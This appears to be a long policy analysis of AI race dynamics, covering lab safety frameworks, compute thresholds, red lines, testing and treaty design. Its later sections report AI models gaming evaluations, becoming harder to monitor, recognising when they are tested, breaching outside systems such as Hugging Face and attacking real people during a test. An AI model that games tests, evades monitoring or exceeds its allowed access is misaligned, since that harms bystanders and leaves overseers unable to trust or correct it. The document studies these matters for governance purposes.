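These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that said nothing got a zero, although most of the commitments did not require disclosure. Security teams also have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. Some commitments fitted a few signatories badly because those companies largely do not develop their own models. A score of 17 percent for weight security is therefore weak evidence that the weights were badly protected, and stronger evidence that the public could not find out whether they were.

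The six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They include the most intense competitors at the frontier, which does not fit a simple account of racing. Wang and colleagues point out that all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. But most of the indicators cover actions that take a large company little time, such as reporting a model's limitations. Hardly any would require a company to delay a release, so the study does not test the sort of promise that companies break in the race models.

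The Seoul commitments come closer, because they included a promise to stop in extreme cases. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after the summit against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Companies generally did not set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without a stated threshold for pausing, it is hard to show that a company has broken its promise to stop. The study graded only written policies, so it could not show whether companies follow them.

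### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made stronger safety commitments than most developers. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set safety levels that required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would temporarily pause training if its models outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

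On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a new policy that no longer contains the pledge. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

1. **The thresholds were ambiguous.** The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, as with biological risks. This left it with a weak case when it tried to persuade other companies and governments to act.
2. **Governments had moved slowly.** Policy had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.
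3. **One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The introduction to the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

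A team that sincerely believes its rivals are less careful will think it very bad to lose to them, and so will accept more risk to avoid losing. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues mean by high enmity, though the team may feel no hostility. If several labs each believe their rivals are less careful, they can all end up taking more risk than any of them wanted.

The company's argument has some force, because a pause by one of several similar labs might only change who builds a dangerous system first. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it had been able to introduce its existing safeguards alone without an unreasonable burden. It therefore gave up the pledge before it had to stop under the pledge. This is some evidence that companies weaken voluntary promises when they see that keeping them will soon become burdensome.

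Critics saw the change as the loss of Anthropic's defining promise, as PC Gamer put it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy published the same day, predicted that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It argued that the old policy had never been as binding as it seemed, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is true, but it also supports the critics' wider point that a company cannot really bind itself with a document it is free to rewrite.

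The change could also matter outside Anthropic. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If companies weaken their frameworks before lawmakers act, laws based on company practice may be weaker too.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter on its own.

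### Policies that depend on rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, sets out what the company will do in three competitive situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, broadly those that could replace its research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall standard, delaying until it can. If a rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant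 effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover the most dangerous case in the race models, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applies. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but every company already has that freedom.

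The policy requires both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if the company decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models would pose the danger anyway. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a dangerously capable system without comparable protection. The company must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism.

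OpenAI's last condition stops it from becoming the least careful developer, but it also ties the minimum standard to whichever developer is least careful. If that developer's safeguards weakened, OpenAI's could weaken too.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider rivals' models in its ordinary risk assessments. When it decides whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, it can take into account whether similarly capable public models with few safeguards already exist, because its own release would then probably add little risk. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security at least matches that of comparable models. The framework does not require the company to disclose that a rival's behaviour influenced its decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, concluded that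 the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company looks at | Whether it has a clear lead, or whether all its close competitors are careful | Whether a rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Whether similar public models have weak safeguards or security |
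| What follows | It promises to delay in those two cases | It may lower its safeguards, but must keep them above the rival's | It may find the risk of its own model acceptable |
| Disclosure | A public risk report, with redactions, must compare competitors if the decision relies on them | It must announce the change | No specific duty |

Such clauses share the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered marginal risk relative to competitors. They argue that asking what a model adds is sensible, but that using a competitor as the baseline is unusual. For example, a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

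They also doubt that companies can apply such clauses accurately. A company would have to establish that a rival's model is as capable as it seems, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not add to the total risk. Companies struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own models, and they cannot see many of a rival's safeguards. A second unsafe model also adds to the total risk, because some harms grow with the number of users and because two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone.

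Even if every assessment were correct, standards could fall over time. Williams and colleagues describe how a single careless company could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once, or how each company could accept small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Armstrong and colleagues describe much the same gradual process, in which each team reduces its safety slightly in response to the others until they reach an equilibrium.

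The clauses at least make the problem explicit. Google DeepMind (2025) calls security a "collective-action problem" because one developer's precautions lose much of their value if others do not take them. An international rule that applied to every frontier developer would remove this excuse. Until such a rule exists, a conditional promise may also be more believable than an absolute one that nobody expects a company to keep.

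### A lab that slowed down alone

OpenAI provided a partial counterexample in the summer of 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, early tests suggested that another forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable of cyberattacks at the "Critical" level of OpenAI's framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Many other projects remained paused until they met stricter security requirements. The new monitoring alone was using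 about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitored.

OpenAI accepted these losses without any guarantee that its competitors would slow down too. A strict reading of the prisoner's dilemma would not predict this, but the game can still explain it, because a lab has less reason to hurry if it expects an accident to seriously harm it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had seen the damage its models could do. It also had its own reputation and systems to protect, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe private reasons for caution of this kind.

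But the pause does not show that companies will wait for verification when it takes months or years. It lasted two weeks, came after a serious incident, and ended when OpenAI decided it should. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI has since released Astra models publicly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its framework, now that its models were reaching the thresholds in it. The changes may well improve the framework, but OpenAI was making them at about the time the rules began to matter most.

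### Faster progress makes waiting more expensive

A month of testing puts a developer further behind when its rivals are improving faster. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

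Suppose that in the two-lab game, faster progress raises the hasty lab's chance of beating a careful one from 0.8 to 0.9. The expected penalty needed to keep mutual verification stable then rises from 18 to 26.5, and the penalty needed to make verifying best in every case rises from 27 to 38.5. Fines set correctly a year earlier would now be too low, even though neither lab had become less careful.

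METR's estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. This may have been the responsible choice, and it is consistent with the race models, in which sharing knowledge of capabilities can increase risk. It also means competition is already limiting what the public can learn about the pace of progress.

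Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Under the July policy, crossing that threshold makes a model "highly capable". Anthropic's commitments about its rivals are therefore much closer to being tested than when it wrote them.

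### Calls for a slowdown and the antitrust suit

If every lab would be better off when all of them verify alignment before deploying, the obvious solution is to agree to do so. Early in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without action from regulators, according to Semafor. Over the following months, leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slowing development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one.

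On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more or wait longer for better products. The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and several executives expressing the same opinion in public is not normally enough.

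The suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails. Company lawyers are likely to be wary of any meeting where rivals discuss when to release their models, and a joint promise to delay is legally the riskiest kind of safety agreement. Sharing test methods or incident reports should be easier to defend, since neither necessarily reduces what customers can buy. Companies could therefore cooperate on the measures that burden them least and avoid discussing timing, which matters most in a race.

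An antitrust exemption could let companies use safety talks to protect their profits or keep out smaller competitors, and outsiders might struggle to tell when this was happening. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

Guidance could make it safer for companies to talk, but it would not stop any of them from breaking a promise to wait. In the two-lab game, a lab that expects its rival to keep such a promise still gains 18 by deploying at once. A law requiring every developer to verify its models could deal with both problems, because it would penalize developers for skipping the checks and companies could obey it without having to agree on anything with one another.

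## Writing a rule that an inspector can check

A law requiring developers to verify their models would have to define verification precisely, because inspectors must be able to recognise a breach before a regulator can punish it. Drafters can choose from four main kinds of rule, and an inspector would measure something different under each.

| Kind of rule | Example | What an inspector would measure | How it fails |
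|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Report every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips, running time, size of the model and its data | Better methods make the number obsolete |
| Capability threshold | Do not release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon | Test results | Tests give unclear answers, and only after training |
| Required procedure | Have outsiders test each model; report serious incidents | Whether the tests, audits and reports took place | A developer can complete every step and still release an unsafe model |
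| Prohibited use or behaviour ("red line") | Never let AI decide a nuclear launch | What people did with the system, or what it did itself | Wording is often vague, and a breach may show only after the harm |

Laws can combine them, as the EU's AI Act does with its compute threshold and the procedures it requires above it.

### Counting computation

The standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

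training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. A model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs

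6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is twelve times the EU's threshold.

An inspector can check this figure against the developer's hardware. The H100, an Nvidia chip that many proposals use as a unit, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second if it is busy half the time and uses 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would need about four weeks for the run. A developer that declared only a tenth of the true figure would have to explain what the chips were doing for the other 25 days.

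The formula overestimates the compute of models that use only part of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of them, the true figure would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, barely above the EU's threshold. The formula also underestimates the compute of "looped" models, which pass each token through the same parameters several times. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) mentions media reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has such a design, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. It is safer to base a rule on the operations a developer actually performs and use the formula only for forecasts.

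Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer to limit what a model can do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they limit the computation used to train it instead because, as Belfield also argues, governments can know that amount before training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that a compute threshold applies whatever the danger turns out to be, including dangers that capability tests miss because nobody has thought of them.

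### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, an ability that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year would take 4 × 10²⁵ next year and less than 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' worth of the average trend.

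Developers also use a growing amount of computation after the main training run. Some goes to post-training, which improves the model, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. A rule can cover this if it defines training broadly enough. Computation can also let a model reason for longer when someone uses it. A cap on training does not limit this, so two models trained with the same amount of computation may differ greatly in what they can do. Scher and colleagues concede that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more intrusive.

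The obvious remedy is to keep updating the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to do this, and point out that the European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. The panel could track a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less computation than the previous record.

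Each cut to the threshold brings more developers and smaller computing clusters under the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that inspectors would become unable to find hidden computing capacity before other parts of the system broke down. The threshold can therefore be lowered only while inspectors can still find the clusters it covers.

### A draft treaty built on numbers

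Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is one of the most specific attempts to write such rules. It divides training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, written approval, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of models that predate the agreement | Prohibited |

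These limits are severe. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much computation as the cap allows, and the model in the worked example would use 120 times as much. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the computation used for leading models in August 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms. They also allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

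For a run in the middle range, the developer's government would provide the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both be present at the site and would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Training could not begin until both had approved it in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes.

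Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would cross the limit by accident. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a prohibited run on an undeclared cluster would be impractically slow. This limit, too, would have to fall as algorithms improved, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible next limit. Partly for this reason, the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. They warn that without such restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

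Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and could make new decisions only by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would keep the list of techniques, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the thresholds. In urgent cases, its director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This would be much faster than amending a treaty, though either country could block a lasting change.

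The numbers are the easiest part of the draft to check. Inspectors would find it harder to read a large body of code and decide whether a technique is new. The technical body could also halt a run that showed "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, and people could easily disagree about what counts as worrisome. Because either country's inspector could veto a run, each government could hold up the other's harmless projects.

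### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. By early December, governments had not reached such an agreement.

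The campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some of its examples prohibit uses of AI, such as delegating nuclear launch authority to it or deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human, while others concern the behaviour of the AI system itself, such as copying itself without explicit human authorisation. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives breaking into computer systems as another example.

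Red lines have a big political advantage over compute thresholds, but they are much harder to inspect. A minister can explain in one sentence why AI should not launch nuclear missiles, but might struggle to say why 10²⁴ FLOP is safer than 10²⁵. There is a clear answer to who can order a nuclear launch, but no nuclear power is likely to show its command system to foreign inspectors. Another of the campaign's examples would ban mass manipulation using systems whose persuasive abilities "demonstrably exceed human expert levels". Inspectors would need an agreed way to measure persuasion before they could apply that rule. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop, but agreeing on wording that an inspector can use is harder than agreeing on a list of dangers.

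A rule about behaviour also has to specify who is responsible, because a model cannot break a law. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached outside systems during tests, which many people would want a red line to prohibit. Drafters could hold the developer responsible for every such event, which is simple to apply but gives developers a reason to hide incidents. Or they could punish only developers that took too few precautions, but inspectors would then be checking procedures rather than behaviour.

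Scher and colleagues faced a similar problem. Their draft prohibits superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test for that. The draft therefore says that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to build it, so an inspector has to prove only the excess computation. Drafters of red lines could do the same, for example by treating any model that copies itself in an agreed test as having crossed the line. How well this worked would depend on how reliable the tests are.

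### What capability tests can settle

When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, it admitted that the capability thresholds it had written for itself had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had also left its higher safety levels largely undefined, because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. Treaty drafters would have the same problem, since they would also be writing rules for models that do not exist yet.

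When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. An international rule could do the same by requiring safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Inspectors would then only need to establish that the evidence was inconclusive. But models already pass most of the quick biology tests, so this rule might soon cover every frontier model. Such broad coverage may be acceptable for a rule that requires cheap safeguards, but probably not for a ban.

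Test scores can mislead, too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines frontier models before release. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model can appear to have solved a difficult task when it has only exploited a weakness in the test, so an inspector who looked only at the score would overestimate the model.

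Testers are also short of time and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) attributed this to rapid development and rising computing costs, and reported that capabilities were becoming harder to measure at the same time. Testing can also be dangerous, since OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a safety test. Unlike a compute threshold, a capability rule therefore needs a secure place for testing and enough time to do it.

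### Could a standard require proof of alignment?

No test can yet prove that a model is aligned, and some of the evidence that testers rely on is getting weaker. On 2 December 2026, AISI published findings on monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Typically, another AI model does the monitoring by reviewing an agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes down as it works.

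Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make monitoring possible across AISI's pre-release model tests. They found that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have more control over what they write. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved". The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

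Models also increasingly suspect that someone is testing them. In one of AISI's tests, the same report says, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of episodes. Doing so does not necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic looked for signs of an effect by examining the model's internal workings during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of a test connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This matters to a regulator, who needs to know how the model will act when nobody is testing it.

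A model that passes every test could still fail often in use. If it goes through 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios without misbehaving, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A model with a failure rate just under that limit could still fail almost 3,000 times a day if it carried out a million tasks daily. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when its input looks like a test. AISI acknowledges that it tests only a limited number of scenarios.

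An inspector can learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. AISI investigated an incident in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In replays, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thought the situation was simulated. A standard could therefore prohibit the release of models that fail certain tests, even though passing them would not prove alignment.

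### Asking for evidence when proof is unavailable

A standard can still require developers to gather evidence and follow set procedures. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. A standard can make each of these a duty. An inspector can then check whether outside auditors tested the final model, whether the developer keeps the records an investigator would need, and whether it reported the last serious incident on time.

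A rule could also require developers to disclose when a model becomes harder to oversee, and to add safeguards when monitoring gets worse. OpenAI has already acknowledged "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, and Google DeepMind has said that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon this way was "more challenging" than with earlier models, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. But *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that nobody has yet established that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Inspectors would also need more access than customers get, since some of OpenAI's models show users only a summary of their reasoning.

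Testers depend on developers' consent unless the law requires developers to give them access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. AISI did later test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but when cooperation is voluntary, a company can choose which models outsiders see. An inspector could easily check whether a company had met a legal duty to provide access.

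The strongest objection is that a developer could do all this and still release a misaligned model. The rule's protection depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If the regulator has to prove danger before it can block a release, most models will go ahead, but if the developer has to convince the regulator first, a cautious regulator might approve nothing. Scher and colleagues prefer to put the burden on the developer. Their draft requires chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how the chips are being used. They treat progress on alignment mainly as a reason to lift the ban later, perhaps after researchers have a record of success over several years and agree on which methods work.

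A less drastic standard could set stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. A customer service chatbot might need only routine tests and incident reports. An agent with access to a power grid might need an outside review that could block its deployment, and limits on what it can do without human approval. These requirements would reduce the damage if the evidence that a system is aligned turned out to be wrong, but they would not verify alignment.

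### When nobody can recall the model

Rules that apply after release depend on someone still controlling the model. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, add safeguards or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run a private copy. A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing the model, but existing copies will keep working. People who run those copies may have no duty to report incidents, and the developer may never hear about the incidents.

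Scher and colleagues accept this limit in their draft. They estimated that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had openly released the weights of many of them. They considered it infeasible to stop people from using these models, so they tried to prevent large modifications by capping further training at 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft would leave unmonitored, could reach that cap in about ten weeks. Smaller changes, such as training a model to stop refusing harmful requests, need far less computation.

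For open-weight models, the important checks must come before release. A rule could require a developer to show that its model stays below the danger thresholds even after others modify it, since they can remove its safeguards. This test is demanding, and a mistake could not be undone. A strict rule would also hinder safety research, because independent researchers can study an open-weight model without its developer's permission. One compromise is a staged release, in which outside testers get the weights first and the public gets them only if the testers find no serious danger.

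## Choosing between a binding treaty and an advisory standard

Once drafters have a rule that an inspector could check, they have to decide whether to make it legally binding on governments. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and states may still ignore it. An advisory standard is quicker to agree on, but a state that ignores it breaks no promise. The choice depends largely on why governments keep international promises, which lawyers and political scientists have disputed since the early 1990s.

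### The case for helping states to comply

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They admit that nobody can measure the general rate of compliance, since it is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore treat a tendency to comply as a working assumption. They find this plausible because governments need not sign treaties that go against their interests, and because officials mostly follow the rules out of routine afterwards, as reassessing the pros and cons of every obligation would take too much work.

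On this view, most apparent breaches have more ordinary causes. The wording may be unclear. For example, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade agreement, banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration had Japanese steelmakers "volunteer" to limit their American sales. Lawyers could argue about whether that broke the rule. A government may also lack the capacity to comply. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent has to regulate power stations and drivers. And some treaties call for social and economic changes that take time.

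If these are the main causes, governments need clearer rules, ways to settle disputes, technical help and openness about what each is doing, and punishment would do little good. *On Compliance* describes military and economic sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes the same two scholars as saying that writing sanctions into treaties is "largely a waste of time".

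They still think it matters whether a rule is legally binding. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded in some limited way. Building the same system in breach of a treaty would have provoked hostility "across the board" and damaged relations for years. A binding AI rule could likewise make a breach more politically damaging, even if the rule set no penalty.

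This theory, often called the managerial school, fits some AI rules well. Many governments have no AI regulator and no staff who could test a frontier model, so threatening them would achieve little. No government can yet verify alignment. The theory fits the United States and China less well for rules such as a limit on training runs, because both have capable officials who could understand the limit and still decide it was worth breaking.

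### The case for enforcement

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is generally high but dispute that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, only one of which has cut rehearsals. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so the member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra that rehearses less may be playing easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose the terms of their treaties and rarely spend years negotiating terms they expect everyone to break, so compliance may be high because the terms are easy to meet.

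Comparing treaties fairly requires knowing how hard each is to comply with. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation and measure it by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. If no developer planned to reach a compute cap, perfect compliance with it would not be evidence of whether a stricter cap would hold.

A simple model illustrates the link between a treaty's depth and its enforcement. Two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent if they had no agreement, and each can punish the other's cheating by raising its own tariffs again for a while. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the deepest cut that holds is about 37 percent. To deter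 cheating, the violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained, so a penalty that only matches the harm to the other side may be too small, even if it seems fair.

The same reasoning applies to the two-lab game, in which a lab gains 18 by deploying immediately while its rival verifies. Suppose the labs play again with each generation of models and value each round at 95 percent of the one before. If the rival retaliates by skipping verification too, both labs get 30 instead of 45, so the lab that cheated loses 15 a round. One round of retaliation doesn't cancel the gain of 18, because the discounted loss is 14.25 (0.95 × 15), but two rounds do, because the loss rises to 27.8.

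If each lab thinks there is an even chance that this round will settle the race, it values the next round half as much as this one. A lab that cheats then loses 15 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ...) = 15 from permanent retaliation, which is less than it gains by cheating. Threats of future retaliation deter less when governments believe that one more model could decide the race, so governments would then need penalties that take effect immediately. Permanent retaliation is also dangerous because it consists of skipping safety checks.

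The history that Downs and colleagues cite mostly supports their argument. Governments deliberately violated the GATT many times, for example by adopting farm subsidies to please domestic industries. When its members agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which authorises retaliation automatically unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which appears to have succeeded without much enforcement, mostly formalised cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

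Both schools cite the case of oil tankers as support. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on deliberate oil discharges had little success. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. An inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, which supports the managerial emphasis on openness. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines. The rule became easier to check at the same time as the penalty became harsher, so it is unclear which change mattered more. The case does suggest that drafters should look for a requirement whose violations are easy to see and penalise.

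Downs and colleagues believe that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still prefer to study enforcement, partly because governments know how to change it. Nobody knows how to make a rival government value safety more, although a serious AI accident might have that effect.

### When governments prefer soft law

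Neither theory explains why governments so often choose advisory standards. Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* treats the choice as a trade-off. Binding law makes promises more believable, which matters most when a state could gain a lot by cheating and others would struggle to notice. Soft law leaves states more freedom, which is most useful in matters of national security and when the future is hard to predict. It also lets strong and weak states compromise when they could not agree on a full treaty.

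With frontier AI, the temptation to cheat is strong, which favours binding law. But governments also regard the technology as a security matter and cannot foresee how it will develop, which favours soft law. This may be why most of the AI agreements they have signed are non-binding declarations.

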